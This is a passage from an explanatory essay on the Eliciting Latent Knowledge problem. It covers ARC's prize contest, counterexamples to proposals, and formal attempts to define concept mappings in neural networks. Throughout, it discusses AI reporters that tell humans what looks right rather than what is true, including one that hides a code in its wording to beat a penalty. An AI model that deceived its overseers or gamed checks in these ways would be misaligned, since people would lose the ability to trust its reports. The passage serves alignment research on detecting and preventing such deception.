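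Passing every test on the list shows only that the breaker needs a new idea to defeat the method. The tests came from methods people already tried, and a new kind of method may fail in a way no earlier one could have. The length of the list is also no guide to how many cases are missing.

### When details may stay vague

Most proposals in the game are a sentence or two long, and most counterexamples are hardly longer. Christiano and colleagues allow this as long as a player could provide more detail when asked. They compare it to a mathematician writing an informal proof that they expect could be formalised. If a player tries to make a counterexample precise and cannot, the players have relied too much on their intuitions.

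Vagueness also saves work, because the breaker first attacks a whole category of methods and the builder fills in details only if the attack fails. The scheme with AI assistants, for instance, leaves out almost everything about how to train them, because the objection about cost would apply however they were trained.

The contest rules make this condition easier to apply. An entrant could submit a broad idea with a new counterexample to the whole category. Otherwise, the entry had to be precise enough for ARC to see how to implement it without guessing what the entrant meant. An author could give an AI assistant the same rule and ask for the missing details at any step. But a fluent assistant may well produce details for an idea that cannot support them, so someone still has to read them.

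### The ELK prize

Through the contest, ARC gave this specification to strangers. An entry earned $5,000 if it handled every counterexample on the list, even if it did not solve ELK. It could earn $50,000 if ARC had not considered it before and either found it promising enough or needed a new idea to break it. When several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with a counterexample that later entries also had to handle, so an entry could fail in February even if it would have passed in January.

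The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in awards for the first round alone.

The largest award of that round, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, whom ARC credits with the idea of requiring the reporter to be continuous. In an example, a robber raises a screen showing a film of the diamond, faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so the video never shows the diamond missing. The world has hardly changed since the ninth attempt, so the direct translator's answers hardly change either. The human simulator's answer, which was "gone" on the first nine attempts,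 changes to "safe". The builder can penalise such jumps wherever the predictor's internal state has changed only slightly. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences, where inserting "not" changes the internal state only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes.

ARC judged that all the prizewinning proposals had passed the earlier tests, yet it gave further counterexamples to each of the main families. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence that a proposal works. Some of the new counterexamples rest on extra assumptions. For example, in one family of proposals, a second model compresses the predictor's state so that questions can still be answered from it but nobody can reconstruct the video. ARC was not sure that the reporter in its counterexample to this idea was computationally feasible.

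Many of the counterexamples have the same structure. The breaker starts with the human simulator, assumes that it needs far less computation than honest translation, and modifies it slightly to satisfy the new penalty. Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary with what is happening. A simulator can pass by using the predictor's state as a random number to choose among the stories that fit the video. Others wanted to detect a simulator by checking whether it helps predict human behaviour, but a simulator with scrambled internals would pass. The most popular winning idea was to reward answers that help another AI system with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A reporter could hide a code in its wording, or in answers that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Entrants could have tried this kind of attack on their own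 proposals before submitting them.

### What the entrants misread

Other entries addressed a different problem. Some added sensors or made them harder to tamper with, but ELK concerns situations in which tampering succeeds. In the public discussion, one newcomer suggested that a chip attached to the diamond could keep sending a signed, timestamped signal. Someone replied that he would detach the chip and leave it in the vault, or, if it wouldn't come off, cut off that piece of the diamond and take the rest. Both comments are about the vault's security, and even a perfect vault would not test whether the reporter is honest.

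The robber also confused readers. One reading group thought he was the adversary and could not see why he would cooperate with the vault's AI system, but the danger ARC had in mind was the system's own plans. Readers also easily miss a condition when they don't understand its purpose. Another suggestion was to reward the predictor for thinking in human concepts. ARC answered that this changes how the predictor learns and may make it worse at predicting, which the problem as written does not allow.

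Learning the rules also took time. Holden Karnofsky, whose proposals would have earned $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board, estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours in total. He had little technical background in machine learning, so a determined outsider could evidently make progress on the problem as written.

The contest is limited as evidence about delegation, though. ARC wrote the problem, answered entrants' questions, gave feedback on outlines and judged the results. It admitted that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It could not always say whether a counterexample was new, since some had the same structure as a listed one but were not identical to it. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, an essay encouraging people to enter, describes the contest as mostly a way to find people ARC might hire, and a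 good failed attempt may be as informative for that purpose as a success.

The Alignment Research Center also found that most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. This suggests that many entrants understood the problem, and that an author who gives one specification to a hundred AI assistants should expect many similar proposals.

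### Counterexamples to the problem itself

A breaker sometimes finds a case where the proposal behaves oddly but nobody can say whether it has failed. *Is ELK enough?* describes a plan that replaces all the sensor data with what the sensors would have shown if the vault had done nothing. The diamond's location is unambiguous, and the plan contains enough information to determine it. Yet with some reasonable predictor designs, even the direct translator would answer "yes" wherever the diamond was. Rejecting the training method would not help, because it has produced exactly the reporter the builder asked for.

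The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a predictor that in some sense does not know whether people are really smiling or someone has tampered with the sensors, so it is unable to answer honestly. ARC notes that this might not count as a failure of ELK, depending on how the terms are defined. Whoever specifies the problem has to decide whether to revise the definition or exclude the case.

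Abram Demski, a researcher on the foundations of agency, made this part of the game in his essay *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022). ("Deconfusion" is his field's word for clarifying concepts before building on them.) In Demski's version, the players collaborate to map out a space of proposals, one guarding against bad plans that look good and the other against good plans that look bad. Words such as "agent", "values" and "beliefs" keep turning up in their disputes. If the players cannot settle a dispute because such a word is unclear, they know which concept needs work. He thinks problems built on confused concepts are best stated informally for now, so that several formal versions remain possible. If an author fixes a definition too early, even a correct answer may not address the problem they meant to pose.

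Mathematicians have long worked this way, according to Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), a philosophical dialogue set in a classroom. The class has a proof that for any polyhedron, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A student then offers a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which the result is 4. Some of the class say this isn't a polyhedron and tighten the definition to exclude it. Others look for the step in the proof that the hollow cube violates and make that step a condition of the theorem. Both responses rescue the theorem, but only the search through the proof shows why it holds where it does. Anyone who excludes an awkward case from ELK should likewise be able to say which part of the problem it violates, to show that the exclusion isn't merely convenient.

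### Does the worst case discard too much?

In the comments on Demski's essay, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, complained that the game leads people to assume one speculative danger after another, until they have discarded simple methods that might have worked and are left with a few contorted ones. His example was a network trained on general data and imitation, then rewarded for approaching a diamond. Breakers object that it may learn to pursue the reward signal. Turner conjectured that early in training such a network has no detailed picture of its own training process, so the reward may strengthen a concern for diamonds first. He allowed that he might be wrong, but he objected to people concluding "so this method won't work" when they could run experiments to find out under what conditions the danger arises.

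Demski replied that the game allows all of this. The builder can respond with Turner's argument, and can test any assumption that is testable. The game can also handle probabilities if the builder claims only that a method will probably work. Demski suspected that the problem was treating counterexamples as conclusive and never returning to the methods they had ruled out. Turner agreed that he had been criticising the practice as he remembered it. They still disagreed about how much experiments on current networks reveal about far more capable ones, and Demski expected them to reveal rather little.

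His reply suits his own version of the game better than ELK's, which rejects a method if it fails in any possible case, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues defend this strict rule by arguing that a method suited to today's systems might break down quickly as systems improve, leaving little time to replace it. They add that people can examine many methods on paper in the time it takes to implement one. If a worst-case solution exists, the rule also narrows the search for it. Christiano put the chance that one exists at perhaps 50%. Given those odds, it would be rash to discard the rejected methods. An author can record each one with the assumption that led to its rejection, so that anyone who later shows the assumption to be false knows which methods to reconsider.

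## Can the problem be stated as mathematics?

In the builder–breaker game, people decide whether a counterexample is good enough. If the problem were stated mathematically, a computer could check at least part of an answer, and an assistant could make thousands of attempts before anyone had to read one. Researchers have written several formal statements of ontology identification, or of something close to it. However, bad answers can still satisfy an exact statement, and almost any answer turned out to satisfy one that researchers already use on real networks.

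### Two models that should behave alike

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early attempt. An agent has an old model, in which its programmers wrote its goal, and a new model that it now considers more accurate. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At every step the agent takes an action *x*, the state changes, and the agent receives a sensor reading. A matrix *T*ˣ gives the probability of each next state for each current state, and a matrix *A* gives the probability of each reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 marks the new one.

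A solution is a matrix φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. If *U* scores the old states, the agent can score a new state by translating it with φ and taking the expected value of *U*. De Blanc also looks for a matrix ψ in the other direction. (He writes it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse.) Each model should be able to simulate the other, so he picks the pair that minimises

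Σ over actions *x* of [*D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣψ)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ).

Here *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly *Q* approximates *P*, added up over all states. It is zero for a perfect match and infinite if *Q* gives no probability to something that can happen under *P*. The first term compares the new model's forecast with the one the agent gets by translating its state into the old model, taking the action there and translating the result back. The formula printed in the paper multiplies matrices of incompatible sizes in the two terms with *A*, so an assistant that ran it would get an error, but de Blanc's description in words makes his meaning clear.

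Carbon-14 makes a small test case, with invented details. The old model has two states, "carbon" and "other", and the new one has three, "carbon-12", "carbon-14" and "other". The only action is to wait, which changes nothing, and the only sensor is a chemical test for carbon. The best φ sends both isotopes to "carbon", and the best ψ sends "carbon" to either isotope with probability ½. Suppose the agent has carbon-12 and waits. The new model forecasts carbon-12 with certainty, but the roundabout forecast gives it a probability of ½, which adds log₂ 2 = 1 bit to the total. Carbon-14 adds another bit and every other term is zero, so the total is 2 bits, and no other pair of maps gives a lower one. A φ that sent carbon-14 to "other" would make the total infinite, because the old model would then predict a negative test where the new one predicts a positive.

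If *U* is 1 for carbon and 0 for anything else, the agent values carbon-14 as highly as carbon-12. The programmers left that question open, and the method's answer depends on which sensor the agent happens to have. Suppose the agent also has a Geiger counter that clicks only near carbon-14. The old model assigns a click zero probability in every state, so every φ has an infinite cost and the method cannot rank them. This is probably not rare, since agents often change models because something happened that the old model had ruled out. The author could repair the statement by giving every reading a small probability, but would have to notice the problem first.

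In de Blanc's own example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four places, then discovers that the corridor has five. Both models allow the same readings, which tell the agent whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. De Blanc started from random matrices and improved them in small steps, reaching several local optima. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old inner places. The agent therefore still heads for the right end, as most people would expect.

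A computer can calculate the loss for any proposed pair of maps, so it can compare two answers. It can't easily show that no better answer exists, and even a loss of zero does not prove that a map is right. For example, if two rooms look the same and one action moves the agent to the other room, the map that matches each room with itself has zero loss, and so does the map that swaps them. An agent told to stay in the first room might use the second map and stay in the wrong room.

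De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. It also needs a list of the new model's states, which the programmers lacked when they could read only the output of AIXI's programs.

### Concepts that another agent must share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, avoid comparing whole models. They ask when an agent, Alice, can be sure that another agent, Bob, is able to express her concept, whatever concepts he uses himself. Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities that neither of them observes directly. A latent variable Λ may satisfy two conditions:

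- Mediation. Once Λ is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy. Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so *H*(Λ | *X*₁) = *H*(Λ | *X*₂) = 0, where *H* is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, in bits.

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately one. A thermometer in either half of the container gives nearly the same value, and once the temperature is known, the positions of the molecules in one half give almost no information about the positions of those in the other.

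The main theorem assumes that Alice's variable and Bob's both satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that hers is a function of his, for every variable he might have chosen, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Redundancy is enough because anything *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common must pass through Bob's variable. Alice's variable is something they have in common, since each observation reveals it, so Bob's variable must determine it. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use *X*₁ as his latent variable, which mediation allows, and Alice's variable would then have to be a function of *X*₁. He could also use *X*₂, so her variable must be a function of *X*₂ as well.

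The theorem also has an approximate version. If Bob's variable satisfies mediation to within *a* bits and Alice's satisfies redundancy to within *b* bits, then someone who knows Bob's variable has at most *a* + 2*b* bits of uncertainty about Alice's. For example, let Alice's variable be a switch equally likely to be on or off, and let the observations be two lamps, each independently showing the wrong state with some fixed probability. Suppose Bob's variable satisfies mediation exactly, so *a* = 0.

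| Chance that a lamp is wrong | Uncertainty about the switch after seeing one lamp (*b*) | Most that can remain for Bob (2*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 11% | 0.50 bits | 1.00 bits |

The switch holds only one bit of information, so the guarantee is uninformative at an error rate of 11%. The bound can be much tighter with more data per observation. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and two batches of 1,000 flips. Anyone who has seen one batch can usually tell whether heads or tails came up more often in the other, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

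Finding a natural latent is a clear task. For a finite table of probabilities, a computer can calculate how far a candidate is from meeting each condition. But the task may have no answer. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be read off either observation and the two observations are independent once its value is known. The two lamps share no such quantity if they are ever wrong. The theorem doesn't settle the separate question of whether the concepts people care about have any counterpart in a given AI system.

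Somebody also has to choose the observations, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents must still work out which words refer to which latent variables. The SmartVault raises a further difficulty. Let Alice's variable be whether the diamond is in the vault, and let the observations be the recordings from two cameras. Suppose that the diamond is stolen one time in a thousand, and that neither camera ever shows the theft. Redundancy fails in those cases, but entropy is an average over all cases and comes to only about 0.011 bits, so the theorem's guarantee looks excellent. Yet a reporter that always answered "the diamond is there" would be wrong about every theft, and ELK rejects a method that fails in any possible case.

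### Does a network carry out a given algorithm?

Causal abstraction is a more practical proposal, because researchers can apply it to the inside of a neural network. The algorithm takes the place of the human's model, and its variables are the concepts to find. Take the task of comparing two pairs of objects and answering "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second does, and a last step that compares the two. To test whether a network works this way, a researcher can swap one variable at a time:

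1. Run the network on a base input, such as AABB. Both pairs match, so the answer is "yes".
2. Run it on a source input, such as ABCC, in which the first pair does not match.
3. Apply an invertible function, called the alignment map, to the activations of one layer in both runs. This rewrites each set of activations as a new list of numbers. In the base list, replace the numbers assigned to "the first pair matches" with those from the source list.
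4. Reverse the alignment map and let the network finish the base run.

With the same swap, the algorithm outputs "no", because one pair now matches and the other does not. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if their outputs agree for every such swap. In practice, researchers report the share of test swaps on which they agree, called interchange-intervention accuracy, and train the alignment map to maximize it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents a variable, so the definition also assigns each variable its own block of numbers. Together, the alignment map and the blocks give a concept mapping for every variable in the algorithm.

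This specification has a definite product and a score that a computer can calculate, but it is far too easy to satisfy. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, given four further assumptions. There must be no more possible inputs than whole numbers, as is true of text. Every layer must keep enough information to identify the input. For every output, each layer must have some state that produces it. And the network must be large enough, with its steps in a suitable order, for the algorithm to fit.

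The second and third assumptions explain why this works. Since the activations identify the input, the alignment map can calculate any variable the algorithm uses. Since some state of the layer leads to each output, the map can move the activations to a state that gives the required answer. A complicated enough map carries out the algorithm itself, so the swaps reveal little about how the network does the task.

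A proof that such maps exist does not mean that training would find them, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it does. They tried three kinds of alignment map on a small three-layer network for comparing pairs. With linear maps (strictly, rotations and reflections), agreement fell substantially at the third layer, as earlier researchers had also found. With a more flexible non-linear map, agreement was nearly perfect at every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network stored its variables. The most complicated maps reached over 80% agreement even on an untrained network with random weights.

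The second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models with public copies from every stage of training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Of the four sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer alignment map gave nearly perfect agreement at every step, including the first. These results extend beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that can do the task.

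Some searches failed. In the first experiment, an algorithm that begins by copying the first object reached only about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small, because the network's activations seem to contain the information. If they are right, a low score may also reflect the map more than the network.

The map for an untrained network is a correct answer under the definition, and an assistant rewarded for a high score would have no reason to look for a different one. The definition allows this degenerate solution even though its wording is exact, because it fails to capture what people meant by saying that a network carries out an algorithm.

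### Restricting the maps

The obvious repair is to allow fewer alignment maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make the class of allowed maps part of the definition, so a network implements an algorithm only relative to that class. They accept the theorem about unrestricted maps and are willing to call the result implementation, because such a map gives someone control over the network's output. But they don't expect it to explain much, because they think a good explanation should help predict what the network will do with untried inputs. For example, if a child uses the algorithm above to compare pairs of shapes and faces, she should also manage when arrows replace the faces.

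An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this standard. They trained an alignment map on sentences with one set of names and found low agreement when they tested it on sentences with different names. Earlier tests, which used new sentences but names the map had already seen, had not revealed the problem. An author can therefore specify that the solver must report the score of the same search on an untrained network, and that the test set must differ from the training set in some way the algorithm should ignore.

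Many researchers restrict themselves to linear maps, on the theory that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The theory is plausible for many concepts, but there is evidence of exceptions, and a linear map cannot find a concept that the network stores another way. Linear maps can also give false answers, according to Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) in *Parasite Features*. They made up a rule of grammar in which "the man next to the counter" takes the verb "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, yet they found an alignment map for a Pythia model with one billion parameters under which swapping the subject's gender changed the number of the verb. Their map rotated the activations and then applied a linear function to only two of the resulting coordinates.

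The explanation involves two directions in the model's activations. One separates sentences with male subjects from those with female subjects. Moving the activations along the other shifts the model's output toward plural verbs. Nothing in the model needs to connect the two, but the alignment map can, and a swap then makes gender appear to control the verb. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever both directions are present and the groups of inputs are far enough apart, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

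Nobody would seriously propose the gender rule, but the next case comes from a published benchmark. A language model may have a variable for carrying the one, as people do when they add 27 and 64. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of these sums right. The slightly larger class of maps found one, and swapping its value had the expected effect on the answer. Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two dimensions that the map had used. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. If the model had depended on this variable to carry the one, accuracy should have fallen much further. Models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't depend on the variable.

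*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a different restriction, limiting how much its linear maps may stretch their inputs. The proof about parasite features uses stretching, so such a limit might remove some of them, but it could not remove all of them because rotations don't stretch their inputs. An author who delegates the search for a mapping should probably ask for both a restricted class of maps and the deletion test, in addition to the score on an untrained network and the different test set.

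### A conjecture about coincidences

The Alignment Research Center has tried to formalise a more basic assumption, that when a model shows a surprising regularity, something inside the model produces it. The center's glider problem relied on this assumption because it required a solver to find whatever produces the regularity. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a general principle of this sort, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. The center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns his principle into a conjecture about circuits.

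A reversible circuit takes a string of 3*n* bits and returns another, in such a way that the input can always be recovered from the output. Say that a circuit *C* has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. The conjecture says that there is a verifier, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size), which takes a circuit and a string of advice and has two features:

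- For every circuit with property *P*, some piece of advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice exists.

To see why *P* would be an outrageous coincidence, let *n* = 5. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs that end in five zeros. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 32 chance of giving an output that also ends in five zeros, so the expected number of such cases would be 32. The chance of getting none is about *e*⁻³², or one in 10¹⁴. Real circuits have the property more often than that because some have an obvious structure that produces it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and a short piece of advice is enough to record this. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some such reason for it, short enough to write down and check.

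The first draft had a trivial solution. It concerned circuits that return a single bit, and the coincidence was that the bit is always 1. A verifier could ignore the advice, try a few random inputs, and accept if every output was 1. The coincidence was also unsurprising, because common kinds of random circuit return the same bit for nearly every input. A second draft, about circuits that never return a string of zeros, fixed the first problem but not the second. ARC then moved to reversible circuits, and says it would revise the statement again if somebody found another trivial verifier. This process is the builder–breaker game applied to a mathematical statement instead of a training method.

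Part of the conjecture is easy to test by machine, because anyone can run a proposed verifier on a circuit and a piece of advice. A breaker could defeat the verifier by generating random circuits and finding advice that it accepts for clearly more than 1% of them. The other kind of failure is harder to demonstrate, because the breaker needs a circuit that has property *P* and a proof that no advice of the allowed length works for it. Small examples may not help much. ARC's Eric Neyman reports that when his colleagues tried one method of generating small circuits with the property, they could immediately see why the circuits had it.

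ARC expects that a verifier would be a step towards formalising heuristic arguments, which make a claim plausible without proving it. A refutation might lead ARC to stop believing that neural networks are explainable, in its sense of the word, and to change direction. ARC adds that the conjecture could be false because of a flaw in its wording that has nothing to do with explanations. It could also be true for an uninteresting reason, which ARC considers more likely, because the advice doesn't have to describe the circuit's structure. Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, would give up on the statement altogether if *P* turned out not to be rare among random circuits, because it would then no longer count as a coincidence.

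An assistant might also be asked for something impossible. If the conjecture is true, ARC thinks it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, in which case nobody could prove it from those axioms. It would be more sensible to ask for a plausible verifier than for a proof. The supporting argument also contains an error. In a footnote, ARC shows that checking *P* is hard by building a reversible circuit from any circuit *C*. ARC writes that the new circuit has the property exactly when some input makes *C* return 1, but by ARC's own construction it has the property exactly when no input does. The argument still works once this is corrected, but an assistant told to prove the sentence as printed would be trying to prove something false.

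A later paper, *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, proves that, with one more assumption, a slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose random neural networks as the baseline for identifying coincidences, which brings the question closer to the systems ARC wants to explain.

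ARC deliberately does not require an explanation that people can understand, which is the largest omission for ontology identification. It doubts that the parts of a network that matter for safety will always be understandable, and hopes instead to use explanations for tasks such as detecting when a network produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. A verifier could therefore accept a complete explanation of why a model predicts so well even if nobody yet knew which part of it concerned the diamond. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online survey of alignment research, ARC currently aims for a method of predicting a network's outputs that is certifiably at least as accurate as sampling them. Anyone can compare the two methods on a particular network, but the certificate requires a proof.

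## Which parts resist crisp statement?

A verdict on the SmartVault depends on what it means for a model to know that the diamond has gone, for its answer to be clearly wrong, and for something inside it to correspond to the diamond. The formal statements don't define any of these terms. The builder–breaker game also requires a breaker's case to be plausible, without defining "plausible". Christiano and colleagues leave all of this to human judgement. More work would probably make some of these terms precise, but others may have no precise definition.

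### What a model knows

A model's state can determine a fact that the model does not know. Suppose a program only stores the number 8,633 and prints it. The number has exactly two prime factors, 89 and 97, but the program has never computed them. If the number had many hundreds of digits, factoring it might be infeasible for anyone. The program still has the information about the factors in the technical sense, which ignores how much computation it takes to extract them. A predictor may likewise hold an encrypted message without being able to decrypt it, and it would be unfair to call its reporter dishonest for not telling us the contents.

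One remedy is to count only what somebody can extract with little work. If a single neuron is active exactly when the diamond is in the room, anyone who finds the neuron can read off the answer. But it is hard to set a limit on how much work to allow. A generous limit may let the reporter do the reasoning itself, as the most flexible alignment maps did on untrained networks, while a strict one excludes the cases that matter most. Christiano and colleagues expect the hardest cases to be ones where a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals, perhaps more complicated than the predictor itself. They add that a reporter could then easily invent the structure people hope to find.

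Their own list of signs of knowledge relies on use instead. Some feature of the computation must track the thing in question, and this tracking must improve the model's predictions. The prime factors fail this test because the program prints its number just as well without them. However, the test does not cover knowledge that a model has but does not need for its predictions.

The list also includes a comparison between the actual world and one in which the model's answer would have been right, but it doesn't specify which of the many such worlds to use. Suppose a robber replaces the camera feed with a recording, and the reporter calls the feed genuine. The reporter fails if we compare with a world where the robber still came, because a genuine feed would have shown the theft. It passes if we compare with a world where the robber never came, because the feed is genuine there too and the forecast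 of an ordinary picture is right.

Christiano and colleagues admit that they don't know how to test for these signs in an arbitrary situation. They can also imagine a model that shows all of them but intuitively lacks the knowledge. They postpone the question because the proposals they have seen fail so plainly that nobody needs to argue about what counts as knowledge. A proposal good enough to raise that argument would be progress. Postponing is sensible while every proposal fails badly, but it doesn't help a judge assess a proposal that almost works.

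### What is clearly wrong

Narrow ELK sets border cases aside, but someone still has to recognise them. For example, an AI system could build a strawberry from scratch. Nobody has decided which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so "Is that a strawberry?" may have no right answer. Christiano and colleagues would ask instead why the object looks like one. The ordinary explanation is that somebody picked it from a plant, which grew from the seed of another plant, and so on back to plants that existed before the system did anything unusual. A reporter that gave this explanation for the artificial strawberry would be clearly wrong.

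Asking about causes helps a little even with miasma. Suppose ten people fall ill after a party, and the person asking can explain such outbreaks only by bad air. Something real produces these outbreaks, so intuitively the reporter should say that miasma was present. If instead a poisoner with the guest list made the ten people ill, the reporter should say that miasma was not the cause, because the likeness to an ordinary outbreak would be a coincidence. Christiano and colleagues offer this only as an imprecise intuition and regard making it exact as a job for philosophy.

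With this change of question, an acceptable reporter need not mention that a system is steering people through choices they think of as random, which a system could do. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain made him. Alice expects no explanation beyond chance, so narrow ELK accepts "chance" as an answer. But if she asks for the capital of France and a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers it, "he learned it at school" is clearly wrong. Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with manipulation of seemingly random choices by other means.

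A better definition settles the border cases its author has thought of, but a concept has what philosophers call open texture if new cases can always turn up that its users' rules do not decide. The discovery of isotopes showed that "carbon" has open texture. Mathematical concepts may have it too, as the argument over the hollow cube suggests, and Zayton (2022) examines how far rigour can remove it from mathematics.

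### Things that exist only in a person's model

Some concepts may have no counterpart in another model. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) begins with an AI system that learns what a person wants by showing pictures of possible worlds and asking the person to rank them. Some of these worlds contain a genocide, but the person notices only if the pictures include news reports of it. The system may conclude that the person prefers unreported genocides to reported ones.

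The person cares about the world rather than the pictures. Wentworth makes this exact by modeling the person as an agent with a causal model of the world, where *X* is all the variables in that model and *u*(*X*) is the value the agent places on them. The agent uses its own probabilities to choose the action with the highest expected value of *u*(*X*). Most of the variables are latent, including trees, cars and other people's happiness. The agent need not have thought of every variable that matters to it, since people care about the happiness of strangers they will never hear of.

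An AI system meant to help the person has two bad options. If it adopts the person's model, its predictions will be as poor as the person's. If it uses its own, the inputs to *u* may not exist there. Wentworth compares this to learning to imitate a text-search program without access to any text. Some concepts should carry over to the system's model, such as "tree", which picks out a pattern that would help almost anyone predict the world. But someone may also sincerely want ghosts to be happy, and if the system's model rules out ghosts, nothing in it corresponds to what that person cares about.

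A solver has to ask whether a correct concept mapping exists before asking which one it is. Wentworth adds that nobody has defined "correspond" in this context. Natural latents, his later proposal with Lorell, give a condition under which another agent must be able to express a concept, but they don't help with concepts that correspond to nothing real, such as ghosts.

Abram Demski replied that researchers should not impose a solution from outside. People often stop believing in things they care about, and they have views about better and worse ways of coping. Someone who stops believing in ghosts, for example, might transfer the concern to the memory of the dead, or drop it. Demski would have the AI system learn which ways of coping people endorse on reflection.

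Demski also doubts that the system should simply trust its own model. If it believes the moon is made of blue cheese and the person does not, its plans may look terrible to the person even if it has the person's values exactly right. He thinks the right mapping depends partly on when a person would defer to the system. That makes the target harder to write down, because two people who lose the same belief may revise their values differently.

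### Recognising the right correspondence

Christiano and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they imagine a predictor whose model contains no diamonds or robbers. The standard example is a predictor that models the world only in terms of fundamental physics, which they consider unlikely. A predictor might instead forecast history from principles about ideas and societies, without representing individual people. The researchers worry most about models too messy to count as either a higher-level or a lower-level description of the familiar world.

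They find some hope in an analogy. Suppose aliens simulating our universe gave us their code, a computer to run it, and the program that turns the results into video. We might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the code ourselves. But once we could run it and see ourselves on the screen, we might find the parts that correspond to people and tables in a few years. The right correspondence might then "click into place".

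They do not accept this as a solution. They want to describe how people would recognise the right correspondence for any model they might be given. The procedure could be far too slow to use, as long as it was clear that a team with enough time could carry it out. They have no such description, and they say that without one they are back where they started.

The feeling that something has clicked would not be enough to show that it is right, because a human simulator's answers always look right to people and so might produce the same feeling. Formal matching has the same weakness. If tampering makes one state of the world look exactly like another, a method such as de Blanc's, which rewards maps that preserve behaviour, will match the first state with the second instead of with "a state in which the sensors are wrong".

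Christiano and colleagues suggest three partial substitutes for the missing procedure.

The simplest definition of the direct translator joins two correspondences, one from the predictor's model to reality and one from reality to the person's model. This explains its purpose, but nobody can describe reality except in terms of some model.

Another approach is to describe a diamond by a few known facts, such as that it is rare, hard and sparkly and comes from the earth's mantle, and then search the predictor's model for something that fits. Everything else people know about diamonds could be used to test the result. However, the description also has to exclude "whatever people would take for a diamond", and it isn't clear that any simple description can.

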